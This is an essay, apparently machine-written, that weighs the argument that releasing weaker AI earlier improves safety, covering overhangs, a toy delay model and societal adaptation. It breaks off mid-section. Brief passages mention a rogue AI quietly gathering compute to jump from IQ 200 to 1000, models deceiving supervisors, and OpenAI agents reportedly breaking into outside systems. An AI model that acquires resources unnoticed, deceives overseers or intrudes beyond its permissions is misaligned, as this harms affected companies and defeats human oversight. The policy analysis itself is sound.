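# Releasing Weaker AI Products Earlier as a Safety Argument

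## What is the claim that releasing weaker AI earlier makes it safer?

Some AI developers argue that selling AI systems early, while they are still weak, makes the technology safer. The best-known advocate of this view is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Under its approach, which it calls iterative deployment, a developer releases a series of gradually stronger systems and uses what it learns from each release to make the next one safer. Critics answer that early products attracted money and rivals, which brought dangerous systems closer. OpenAI's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, and both the company and its critics think that mishandling AGI could be catastrophic.

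The products in question are mostly language models, which are programs that predict the next piece of a text. Engineers start with a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, and run a huge quantity of writing through it. After each guess, they shift the numbers so that the right continuation becomes a little more likely. A model that predicts well across all that writing has learned a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning. But it is trained only to continue text, so if a customer types in a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, because lists of questions are also common in the writing it learned from.

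Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) narrows that range by training the model towards answers that people rate highly. People compare several answers to the same request and mark the ones they prefer. Engineers use those judgements to train a separate scoring program, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The model now mostly answers the question, keeps to the format the user wanted and turns down some dangerous requests, though an answer that people rate highly isn't always true or harmless.

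RLHF began as a tool of alignment research, the effort to get AI systems to act as their developers and users intend. A model that does what its user intends is also one that an office worker can use without special skill and that a company can charge for. OpenAI has cited its move from GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to the more obedient InstructGPT and then to ChatGPT as an early example of progress in making models aligned and steerable. The same sequence is the early history of its product line, and it is hard to see how the company could have had either without the other.

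### How OpenAI states the claim

The best-known version of the claim is in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which the company published in February 2023. Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to deploy successively more powerful systems and gain experience of running them in the real world, because "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". He argued that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks themselves, adjust the economy and pass regulation. He feared "one shot to get it right" scenarios, in which people have no experience of running weaker systems when the first powerful one arrives and can't correct a mistake by trying again.

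"Weaker" means less capable than later systems, not weak compared with other systems of its time. ChatGPT was among the most capable systems that ordinary people could use when it came out. "Earlier" is more ambiguous. It can mean before a dangerous system exists, or sooner than the company would otherwise have released. Altman's reasons concern the first meaning. They support a developer getting some practice before AGI, but they leave open whether that practice should start this spring or in two years.

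Altman also wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, in which case OpenAI would significantly change its plans. The harms he listed were empowering malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and "accelerating an unsafe race". He also gave a reason for wide access that has little to do with safety, namely that more use of AI would do good and would spread power and new ideas. That may be right, but it isn't evidence that early release prevents accidents.

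OpenAI has held this position since. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called iterative deployment one of the most important things the company had figured out, and wrote that "society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability". He added that it was not the company's only safety strategy, since OpenAI also had to build safe systems and do technical alignment work.

### Two pictures of progress

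OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) stated the theory behind the claim more plainly. The company described two views of how AGI might arrive and said it had moved from one to the other.

On the discontinuous picture, AGI arrives at a particular moment. AI systems solve toy problems until, rather suddenly, one of them can change the world. Developers can only rehearse for that moment, and they learn about safety by treating today's systems with far more caution than those systems seem to deserve. OpenAI gave its own conduct in 2019 as an example, when it at first held back GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of malicious use. (Miles Brundage, formerly its head of policy research, disputes this history: The Decoder reported his view that the gradual release of GPT-2 already followed the iterative philosophy.)

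If AI progress is continuous, the first AGI is one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI says that in this setting deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

The argument depends on progress being continuous. If it is, a newly released system that goes wrong does limited damage, because it is only somewhat more powerful than systems people already cope with. Its failures are also informative, because the next system will be similar enough to go wrong in similar ways. If a jump lies ahead instead, the failures of today's chatbots reveal little about the system that comes after it. Releasing chatbots still has drawbacks in that case, because some users will misuse them to do deliberate harm and the revenue may bring the jump sooner. OpenAI observed that ChatGPT's release was a Rorschach test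 for people in the field. Those who expected continuous progress saw an opportunity to learn, while those who expected a jump saw a setback for safety.

"Continuous" can mean only that ability grows smoothly, but the argument also needs the ways in which systems fail to change gradually. Otherwise, lessons from weaker systems don't carry over to stronger ones. For example, a model that cannot deceive its supervisors might score only a few points below one that can on every test of ability. Yet good behaviour would be strong evidence that the weaker model is safe and poor evidence that the stronger one is.

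OpenAI concedes part of this. In the same document, it cautioned that insights from earlier models or different training methods are useful but not definitive for future ones. It called models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer a new paradigm, and wanted to understand them by watching people use them. It also expected that some future models might be too risky for ordinary release, and suggested tightly restricting the settings in which they are used, limiting access to trusted users, or releasing tools the AI system had developed instead of the system itself. Altman had gone further in 2023. Even if the transition started slowly, he expected it to go quite quickly in its final stages, once AI could speed up its own development. If he was right, learning from release works best in the early years, when mistakes do the least harm, and worst towards the end.

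### Three benefits, premise by premise

The claim joins three benefits that rest on different facts, and a reader can accept one and doubt another. One of them concerns sudden jumps:

1. The ingredients of strong AI, such as computer chips, investors' money and knowledge of how to get the most out of a model, pile up even while companies hold products back.
2. Restraint therefore leaves a growing store of potential that nobody is using. Researchers call such a store an overhang.
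3. Sooner or later some developer draws on it, and does so fast.
4. A fast jump is more dangerous than the same climb in small steps, because people have less time to notice mistakes and correct them.
5. Early products use up the potential as it appears, so that less of it is left for a jump.

Altman made a strong form of this claim in a note to the 2023 essay. He sorted possible futures by timelines and takeoff speed. Timelines are estimates of how long it will take AI to reach a given, usually dangerous, level of capability, and takeoff speed is how fast AI then moves from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was short timelines with a slow takeoff, because short timelines seemed to make coordination easier and to leave less spare computing power to fuel a fast takeoff. The weakest part of this reasoning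 is its first assumption, that the ingredients of AI progress accumulate regardless of what companies sell. If chip makers build more factories because AI products sell well, releasing a product early adds to the supply of computing power instead of using it up.

The benefit that OpenAI mentions most often is time for society to adapt:

1. People and institutions learn to live with a technology mainly by using it, and forecasts are a poor substitute.
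2. Weak systems do harm on a scale that society can absorb, so the early lessons come cheap.
3. The laws, defences and habits that people build in response stay useful against stronger systems.
4. Enough time passes between one level of capability and the next for people to build them.

In 2023, Altman argued that experience matters, noting that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far. His 2026 essay gives an example of a useful defence. As models get better at finding security holes, developers can use them to secure widely shared software and critical infrastructure. However, access alone may not produce much adaptation. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) calls the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it immense. It also describes two schools of thought. In one, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press, and people have a chance to adjust.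 In the other, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, develops and spreads faster than anything humanity has seen, and ordinary regulation can't do much about it. On the second view, society has too little time to adapt between levels of capability, whatever the release dates.

Evidence about alignment is the remaining benefit:

1. Developers cannot foresee, from theory or from laboratory tests, all the ways in which a model will go wrong.
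2. Large numbers of users put a released model into situations that no tester thought of, and failures come to light.
3. The developer notices the failures and finds out why they happened.
4. The correction, or at least the understanding behind it, carries over to a more capable model.
5. The developer finishes this work before it builds that model.

OpenAI says that foresight is limited, and concludes that it must test systems in the real world as well as in experiments. That conclusion does not by itself justify selling a product. Altman wrote in 2023 that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, but researchers can do such work on a model that the company never sells. In November 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into outside companies' systems, Altman spoke at a New York Times conference. 凤凰网's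 *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026) reported in Chinese that he described the break-ins as lessons and defended iterative deployment, arguing that contact with reality is the only known way to make the technology safe. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* covered the same event, along with a lawsuit in which California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI failed to contain experimental AI systems. OpenAI disputes the allegations. But if the systems were experimental, the lessons came from a company running its own unfinished models, and they are weak support for selling finished ones.

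### The objection

Critics start from the same fact as the advocates, that aligned models are useful ones, and follow the money:

1. A model that reliably does what its user wants is a product that people will pay for.
2. Sales and publicity attract investors, and they persuade rivals to build products of their own.
3. More money and more competitors make research on the next models go faster than it would have gone anyway.
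4. Dangerous systems therefore arrive sooner, in a race in which any developer that stops to check for safety loses ground.
5. The time and caution lost in this way outweigh what developers and the public learn from the early products.

OpenAI does not dispute that such a race would be harmful. Altman named it as a possible downside in 2023, and at the 2026 conference, according to TheWrap, he said that "the race dynamic in the fog of war" was a bad thing and that more caution was needed. Neither remark shows whether OpenAI's products made the race worse, which depends on what would have happened without them. Their effect was small if a rival was about to launch something similar, but large if ChatGPT set off spending that would otherwise have come years later.

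The objection directly contradicts the overhang argument, because a product cannot both use up the available money and chips and multiply them. It weakens the adaptation argument, because people get early experience of AI but then have less time to act on it. It does not dispute that releases produce evidence about alignment. A critic can agree that ChatGPT taught OpenAI a great deal and still think the lessons weren't worth the acceleration, so that part of the disagreement is about how large the two effects are.

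### Three decisions that people confuse

Much of the argument goes astray because "releasing early" can refer to three different choices.

One decision is whether to make a model useful enough to sell. OpenAI made this decision when it turned GPT-3, which continued text, into InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which follow instructions. The objection about money and rivals is strongest here, because there isn't much to sell until somebody does this work.

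Another question is whether to release a model that already exists. In early September 2026, Altman announced that OpenAI would soon launch its model Astra. He wrote that Astra had finished training some time before, according to The Tribune's *Balancing capabilities and safeguards crucial for next-gen AI models, says Sam Altman*. OpenAI had already spent the money and had the capability, so the remaining question was who else would get to use it.

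Releasing a model and deciding how fast to develop the next one are separate choices, and a company can do the first while slowing the second. As OpenAI was launching Astra, Altman said in the same post that the company had been slowing development of later models, as needed, to leave room for work on safety and alignment.

An argument for releasing a finished model does not by itself support building the next one faster. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, releases it in June and finishes its successor in December. It has six months to learn from real use before the successor exists. Releasing in March instead would give it nine months, which is the benefit advocates claim. But if the developer also speeds up and finishes the successor in June, it has only three months, fewer than if it had released late and kept its old pace. The time for learning is the gap between one model's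 release and the completion of the next, so earlier release lengthens it and faster development shortens it. The same is true of society's time to adapt.

The case for early release supports faster development only with a further premise. The note to Altman's 2023 essay contains one, that short timelines keep spare computing power from piling up. Other possible premises are that safety researchers need stronger models to study, or that a more careless rival will otherwise build them first. Any of these might be true, but they are claims about the pace of development, and millions of satisfied chatbot users are not evidence for them.

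In 2026 OpenAI began to treat the pace of development as an issue in its own right. Altman said in September that AI companies' earlier safety frameworks dealt mainly with deploying finished models, and that attention now had to shift to development itself. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported his example that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, before any major reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model considerably more capable. He said that pacing did not mean stopping. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor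 a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, among other evaluations as a common yardstick, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

The three decisions are separate but financially linked. Income from a released model helps pay for training its successor, and a competitor's launch pressures other developers to move faster. A developer that wants to learn from releases without speeding up development has to slow itself some other way, which is expensive for a company acting alone. Anews reported that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September to work on safety and security, and that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for standards that would also bind its rivals.

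## Would holding products back only cause a faster jump later?

The fear that waiting will cause a sudden jump is older than OpenAI. In the 1980s and 1990s, several forecasters argued that computers as powerful as the human brain would become cheap within a few decades, that the software to match would probably follow within about two more, and that human-level AI would therefore arrive before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg examined that argument in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), which they presented at a conference in Munich. Sandberg summarized their talk the next day in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), about how the arrival of human-level AI would differ if the software turned out to be the hard part.

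If the software is easy, researchers build a human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough computer, and the AI takes up nearly all their hardware. They can't run many copies, and further progress has to wait for better machines. If the software is hard, computers keep getting cheaper while nobody knows how to use them for this purpose. When somebody finds the missing insight, existing machines can run many copies of the new system at once, or a much larger and faster version. Sandberg called this surplus computing power a hardware overhang. He concluded that an early arrival would probably be gradual and a late one sharp. He worried about a sharp arrival because it would leave most societies unprepared, with little time to make the AI docile and strong incentives to cut corners on safety.

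He also had a reason to think software was the bottleneck. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had improved far less.

Altman's 2023 note, in which he favors short timelines, applies this reasoning to today's AI industry. But circumstances have changed since 2010, when hardware improved regardless of what AI researchers did. It followed Moore's law, the long-running trend of chips offering more computing power at the same price, and the customers who paid for these improvements mostly wanted personal computers, phones and servers. According to an argument quoted in *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011), the overhang therefore grew every year the AI problem stayed unsolved. Today AI companies are among the chip industry's most important customers, so the amount of hardware in the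 world depends partly on how well AI products sell.

Language models also weaken Sandberg's reassuring argument about early arrivals. Training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) estimates that the hardware used to train a human-level language model could run roughly a million or more copies at the same time. If that is roughly right, even a developer who trained such a model at the limit of its budget would have enough machines to run a huge workforce of copies the day training ended, so arriving early would not remove the surplus. However, the estimate comes from a forum post, and a million copies of a human-level system may be much less dangerous than one system far above human level.

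### Four kinds of overhang

Part of the trouble is that "overhang" has several meanings. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software does. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* emphasizes new algorithms that suddenly make far better use of existing hardware. The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* says there is no agreed definition. Its writer asked some friends what the term meant and got several answers, most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The writer called this definition useless because, with good enough methods, human-level AI would need very little hardware, and preferred to use the term to mean that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. A commenter suggested separating the room for a jump before AGI from the room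 that the first AGI would have to improve its own algorithms afterwards, and wondered which of them Altman had meant.

For the question of whether to hold products back, it helps to sort overhangs by what is lying unused.

A **compute overhang** consists of money and chips that developers could suddenly apply to AI. Suppose the most expensive training run costs $1 billion, investors are willing to pay for a $10 billion run, and the chips for it are already in data centres being used for something else. A developer could then start the larger run as soon as it decided to.

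An **elicitation overhang** is the set of abilities a model has that nobody has drawn out. OpenAI built ChatGPT from the same language model as its earlier InstructGPT. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, says the team used a similar training method with small adjustments and added some conversational data, which had "a big positive impact". A modest amount of extra training made the existing model much better at conversation.

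A **perception overhang** exists when people underrate existing AI systems. Before ChatGPT's release, any software developer could pay to use models that were about as capable, but most of the public did not know what those models could do.

A **use overhang** exists when people have a capable system and do little with it. OpenAI reports in *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) that, among monthly active users of its paid Enterprise service, 19 per cent had never tried the data analysis tool, 14 per cent had never used the models that reason at length before answering, and 12 per cent had never used search.

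These kinds of untapped potential get used up at different speeds. An investor can close much of the perception gap by trying a chatbot for an afternoon. A hospital that wants to make full use of one has to reorganise its records, train its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes, which takes years even if everyone is keen. Untapped potential could cause a jump only if people can use it quickly, so a large use overhang may be a reason to expect slow change.

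### What OpenAI means by "capability overhang"

OpenAI's use of the word "overhang" has shifted. In 2023 Altman warned of a "compute overhang", spare computing power that could feed a fast takeoff. In January 2026 the company began campaigning about a "capability overhang", which *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defined as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. Three days later George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs the company's programme for governments, described it as a gap between those who make good use of AI tools and everybody else. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) warned that a few countries would pull ahead and others would find it hard to catch up.

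Both descriptions fit the use overhang. The concern is lost income and inequality between countries, and neither text treats the gap as unused potential that might suddenly be released. The word "overhang" in OpenAI's 2026 publications is therefore not a reliable sign that they are repeating Altman's argument about takeoff.

The measurements have their own weaknesses. OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while it works on an answer, and took them as a sign of how deeply people use it. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user, and the average OpenAI employee used fifteen times as many. These figures compare users with one another and don't measure the gap between typical use and what the model can do, and OpenAI concedes that the comparison is an imperfect proxy. Using more tokens also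 doesn't necessarily mean getting more value. Heise, a German technology outlet, objected in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* that greater use would mainly benefit OpenAI.

Even with those reservations, the figures are evidence against the hope that early release will narrow the use overhang. The Enterprise customers who had never used data analysis already had access to it and were paying for it. OpenAI wrote that the gap grows as capabilities move beyond simple chat and won't close on its own. If so, faster releases would tend to widen the overhang, because new models would add abilities more quickly than people change their habits.

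### ChatGPT as a perception gap

ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 is the clearest case of people suddenly noticing capabilities that already existed. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven that it was "not a fundamentally more capable model" than its predecessors and that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the work on ChatGPT, said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability, but that ChatGPT was more accessible, more usable and better at working out what a person wanted.

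OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to be a hit. Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that GPT-4, a much stronger model, had already finished training by then, so nobody at OpenAI was that excited about a chatbot built on the older GPT-3.5. Thirty or forty friends and relatives had tested it and basically liked it, but nobody raved. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it". According to a Forbes passage that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn in favour of more specialised tools, then revived it after those failed to catch on inside the company and rival AI tools took off outside it. In another account he quoted, staff bet on how many users it would have in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed a million in five days. It had reached 100 million users by January,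 according to estimates cited in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023).

Part of the surprise came from improvements in the model itself. Schulman also told Manke that ChatGPT made things up slightly less than earlier models, which may have been just enough of an improvement to make it useful. Fedus credited the conversational data. So OpenAI had drawn out some ability as well as showing it to the public. But the model changed much less than people's beliefs about AI did, and most of the surprise came from a free web page that anyone could type into.

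The episode gives limited support to the case for early release, because OpenAI had already been releasing its models step by step. It had offered GPT-3 to developers from 2020 and InstructGPT from January 2022. Those releases technically counted as iterative deployment, but they barely changed the public's picture of AI. Public understanding caught up abruptly, once ordinary people had a product they found easy to use. Within months, Heaven reported that companies and investors worldwide were joining "yet another gold rush" around language models.

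Holding ChatGPT back might have made the shock larger, because GPT-4 was already finished. If OpenAI had waited and launched GPT-4 as its first easy-to-use chatbot, a public that knew little about language models would have started with one considerably stronger than ChatGPT. But the people in charge could hardly have planned the earlier release as a safety measure, because they misjudged the public's reaction by a factor of ten or more. Leike said the team still did not understand what had caused that reaction.

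### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano worked on the first RLHF experiments at OpenAI, later led its team working on RLHF for language models, and left at the start of 2021. In January 2023 he defended that work against critics who said it had made AI profitable and hastened dangerous systems. He argued partly from the perception overhang.

Christiano argued that if researchers had avoided RLHF, models would have stayed awkward to use, people would have kept underestimating them, and investment would have grown more slowly for a while. But people would eventually have realised their mistake, and money and effort would then have poured in faster, making the change more abrupt. He similarly argued that slowing the growth of spending on training now would lead to faster growth later from a lower starting point. He expected these effects, together with the greater value of safety work done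 close to the dangerous systems, to "claw back most of the benefits" of the delay.

Christiano claimed that the delay is worth much less than it looks, not that restraint is useless or makes things worse on balance. He weighed the remaining benefit against what RLHF had contributed to alignment research.

Christiano's defence also included a point that is in tension with this one. He thought RLHF was not very important to AI companies' income at the time, because other techniques, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well. If that is true, companies that avoided RLHF would soon have made usable chatbots by other means, and the public would soon have become aware of AI's abilities anyway. Avoiding RLHF would then have caused only a small delay and a small overhang. If RLHF was commercially decisive, both would have been large. The two points are best read as answers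 to different critics. The overhang argument answers those who think RLHF brought AI forward a lot, while those who think it brought AI forward only slightly have little to object to. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, which other people in the discussion thought was too low.

He also held that it would be significantly better if the training runs that produce transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. A higher cost leaves less room to scale up quickly once systems become dangerous. If a dangerous system costs $1 billion, a large company that sees what it can do might pay ten times as much for the next one within months. If it costs $10 billion, the same step costs $100 billion, which few organisations can raise and nobody can spend discreetly. The higher price also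 keeps out more would-be builders. Sandberg's early-arrival scenario, in which the first system uses nearly all the hardware its builders can afford, rests on the same idea.

The preference also has a drawback. An industry that can afford $10 billion training runs has less room for a sudden jump than one that spends a tenth as much, but it also has more staff, more data centres and more investors waiting for a return, all of which push it towards the next step.

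### A toy model of delay

Whether an overhang cancels a delay depends on growth rates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous model needs a training run 125 times as expensive as the largest run today. Spending doubles every year until investors and the public recognise what AI can do, then grows fivefold every year. If a striking product makes them recognise it now, spending takes three years to rise 125-fold, because 5 × 5 × 5 = 125.

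Now suppose that the developer holds the product back for a year. Spending still doubles during that year, so it has a 62.5-fold rise left to make. If it then grows by a factor of *g* each year, the total time in years is

1 + ln(62.5) / ln(*g*)

The answer depends heavily on *g*, the speed of the catch-up.

| Recognition comes | Yearly growth afterwards | Years until the dangerous model | Years taken by the last tenfold rise |
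|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5x | 3.00 | 1.43 |
| One year later | 5x | 3.57 | 1.43 |
| One year later | 6x | 3.31 | 1.29 |
| One year later | 7.9x | 3.00 | 1.11 |
| One year later | 10x | 2.80 | 1.00 |

If spending after the delay grows at the old fivefold rate, the year of waiting gains almost seven months. The other five months are lost without any catch-up effect, because spending still grew during the delay. The last tenfold rise, when the models come closest to being dangerous, takes 1.43 years with or without the delay, so restraint moves the schedule later without compressing it.

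Delay makes the dangerous model arrive sooner only if spending grows more than about 7.9-fold a year (the square root of 62.5). At tenfold growth, the delay brings the model forward by two and a half months and shortens the final stretch by five months.

Christiano's claim that most of the gain disappears requires much less than that. With these numbers, a catch-up rate of just over 5.2x wipes out half of the year's delay. At 6x, a delay still puts off the dangerous model by almost four months, but it shortens the last tenfold rise by nearly two. The developer gains about five and a half months at the beginning and loses not quite two at the end, so the delay is a bad trade only if a month near the end is worth more than about three months at the beginning, as some people think it is.

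The break-even rate also depends on the assumption that spending doubles during the waiting year before recognition. The rate would rise to about 11x if spending stayed flat that year, and fall to about 6.5x if it tripled. In the model, recognition also happens all at once on a single day, and the cost of a dangerous model stays fixed, although cheaper chips and better methods would reduce that cost over time.

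Delay shortens the dangerous stretch only if the catch-up is faster than the trend it interrupted. Growth that speeds up when the delay ends is not enough, because growth would also have sped up without the delay, only sooner. If ChatGPT had been delayed, the catch-up would have had to be faster than the boom that actually followed its release, which was already a period of very rapid investment. Nobody can observe the same industry with and without the delay, so any figure for *g* in the delayed world is a guess. The guess might be high because a more impressive first product might persuade more investors at once, and rivals might have better hardware to buy by then, but there are also physical reasons for a low one.

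### How fast could a catch-up run in 2026?

Investors can move money in a week, but data centres take much longer to build. A large training run needs processors, fast memory chips to supply them with data, and a great deal of electricity. New chip factories take years to build, and a new data centre needs a power supply. OpenAI's plans involve many suppliers. By the time of Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, shortly after the launch of GPT-5, the company had announced deals with the processor designers Nvidia and AMD, the memory-chip maker Samsung, and the data-centre operator Oracle. The January 2026 report *Ending the Capability Overhang* adds a hydropowered site in Norway and a planned A$7 billion campus in Sydney.

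These limits weaken the overhang argument. Suppose every major developer tried to increase its spending tenfold in one year, but chip makers could only triple their output. Much of the extra money would go into higher prices, and computing would grow about threefold. In the toy model, the rate that matters for capability would then be three, however much investors wanted to spend. If the industry was already buying everything suppliers could deliver before the delay, growth afterward could not be much faster than the old trend, and a year of restraint would keep most of its benefit.

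These limits apply to new hardware, however, and a developer can also switch hardware it already has to training. Willison quotes Altman as saying in August 2025 that most of what OpenAI was building out was for inference, the work of running finished models for users. If a company used a fifth of its suitable chips for its largest training run and the rest to serve customers, it could run a training job five times as large by diverting all of them, without buying anything. In the toy model, that is a whole year's growth in one step. The company would have to turn away paying customers, so it would do this only under heavy pressure or for a very large prize, and competing with a rival close to AGI could well involve both. The real increase would be less than fivefold, because chips that are good at serving customers aren't always ideal for training and linking scattered sites into one run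 is difficult.

Shortages of chips and power also provide almost no protection against jumps that come from better methods. If researchers find a way to get the same performance with a tenth of the computing, every existing data centre can do ten times as much of that work as soon as its owner learns the method. OpenAI improved ChatGPT a good deal with a little conversational data and no new underlying model.

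### Alexander's compute argument

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander based an argument for early research on this worry. He disagreed with OpenAI's 2023 essay, but in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) he tried to reconstruct the best reasoning that might lie behind it. One part, which he called the compute argument, uses IQ as a rough stand-in for capability.

He supposed that people can probably cope with an AI a little smarter than they are, with an IQ of about 200, but perhaps not with one of IQ 1000. The period between the two is especially valuable because researchers could study systems that are dangerous enough to be informative but still weak enough to control, and those systems, mostly on the researchers' side, could do some of the work. The aim is therefore to lengthen that period. If people do a great deal of AI research now, they will find the easy improvements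 in algorithms. By the time an IQ 200 system exists, the only way to get much further will be to buy more computing power, which is slow and conspicuous. A company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs time to raise $1 billion, and people will notice if terrorists or a rogue AI order a billion dollars' worth of chips. If researchers hold back, the IQ 200 system could find the easy improvements by itself and reach 1000 before anyone noticed.

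This is Sandberg's argument with better algorithms in place of the missing software. It has an advantage over the version based on perception because it assumes only that AI research has a stock of easy discoveries that runs out, not that investors panic or that the public is slow to notice AI progress. Whether the stock does run out is uncertain. Nobody knows how close current methods are to the best possible ones, so ten more years of research might nearly exhaust the easy gains or hardly touch them. A capable AI might also find improvements that human researchers would never have reached, in which case their earlier work would have used up little of what the AI could find.

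The argument also supports research, not product sales in themselves. A laboratory could look for better algorithms for years and publish its findings without releasing a chatbot. Products matter to the argument only because their revenue pays for research, and that revenue also pays for computing power. If research and computing power grow together, the easy discoveries may be gone by the time an IQ 200 system exists, but that system will have far more chips.

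Alexander did not accept the argument he had reconstructed. He argued that giving up time now to gain time later makes sense only if the later time materialises, if a little of it is worth a lot of time today, and if everyone involved does their part when it comes. He doubted all three. Companies that hurried in the early years would have to act responsibly once the stakes were high, and use the slow period for safety instead of lucrative products. The compute argument can be right about algorithms and still fail, because an interval between IQ 200 and IQ 1000 helps only if people stop and use it.

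### Do the builders of data centres enlarge the overhang?

When an AI company warns of a compute overhang, critics can reply that the companies themselves are building it. OpenAI gave that warning in 2023, and by 2026 it was arranging new data centres on several continents. The report on the capability overhang presented these data centres as part of the remedy, because more people using AI more deeply would require more machines. Closing that overhang in this way adds to the world's stock of AI hardware.

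The strength of the objection depends on which jump one fears. If the fear is a sudden increase in the size of training runs, a new data centre adds to the overhang only when it stands idle or does something less important than training. A company that put every new chip straight into its largest run would avoid an overhang, though it would also reach dangerous capability sooner and so use up the time that the critics wanted to save. But if Altman's remark about inference is a guide, OpenAI was not putting every chip into training.

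If the fear is that a powerful new model will immediately run in enormous numbers, as in the AI Impacts definition, the objection is correct. Machines that serve millions of customers can switch to running millions of copies of a new system within a day. Products create the demand for those machines, so a world with fewer AI products would have fewer such machines.

A defender could answer that companies would have built the hardware anyway. This was a strong answer in 2010, when demand for ordinary computers drove Moore's law. It is much weaker for data centres that companies build specifically to run AI, although rivals might well have built some of them if OpenAI had not. Alexander's point that computing power grows slowly and in plain sight is a better defence, since governments can count data centres. But it is weaker for changes in how companies use their chips. Nobody outside a company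 can easily tell when it moves ten thousand chips from answering customers' questions to running its own research.

The compute overhang is a better argument against a cap on training alone than against a delay in selling. If a government capped the size of training runs while chip production and data-centre building continued, an overhang would build up, much as Altman's note and Sandberg's argument suggest. A company that held back a product would reduce the income that pays for chips, so less hardware would accumulate. Sandberg's 2010 list of possible precautions against a late, sharp jump included limiting the supply of hardware by deliberately slowing Moore's law, though he doubted that anyone would want to do it.

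## Does earlier release give society time to adapt?

Early release could help even if holding products back would not cause a jump, because people and governments might still need time to adapt, which OpenAI hoped to give them. ChatGPT has been public for four years, long enough to check how people used that time.

### What adapting involves

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. They describe five steps that lead to harm: someone develops a capability, it becomes available to users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and wider consequences follow. Companies and governments can intervene in the first two steps by changing what developers build or whom they let use it, while adaptation covers the last three.

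In one of the framework's examples, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff, hoping to reach its secret files. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping staff contact details private, which the framework calls avoidance. It can make an attempt less likely to succeed by training staff to recognise such emails and letting only a few people open the most sensitive files, which is defence. It can also plant false documents among the files, a remedy that limits what a foreign power learns if the criminal gets in anyway and sells them.

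To put such measures in place, a society has to identify the risk, compare possible responses, carry one out and measure whether it worked. The later steps can be slow even when a danger is well known. Bernardi and colleagues point out that it took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its harms.

Releasing a product mainly speeds up the first step, identifying the risk, and it is only one of several sources of information for that step. Governments can learn about a coming model from reports of large training runs, and testers can examine a finished model before anyone sells it. Release adds records of how people use the model and what goes wrong, which are hard to get any other way. But a hospital that learns of a new kind of attack still needs money and staff to replace its old computers.

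Later work tries to measure how well a society can do all this. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi et al., 2025) distinguishes the capacity to cope, by keeping existing arrangements going, from the capacity to adapt, which may mean replacing them. For example, a school might cope with chatbots by returning to handwritten exams, or adapt by changing what it teaches. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, on the grounds that they make society more vulnerable. Wide early use therefore teaches people about AI but also exposes more of society to attacks and accidents.

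*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) bases the decision to release a model partly on how much harm society can absorb at the time, so the same model can be safe enough to publish in one society and too dangerous in another. On this view, waiting helps only if defences improve in the meantime, and there is little evidence on whether they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience as uneven and largely untested.

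### The time between warning and danger

Let *W* be the time between when defenders learn of a capability and when attackers can use it, and let *R* be the time defenders need to choose and carry out a response. Adaptation works if *R* is less than *W*.

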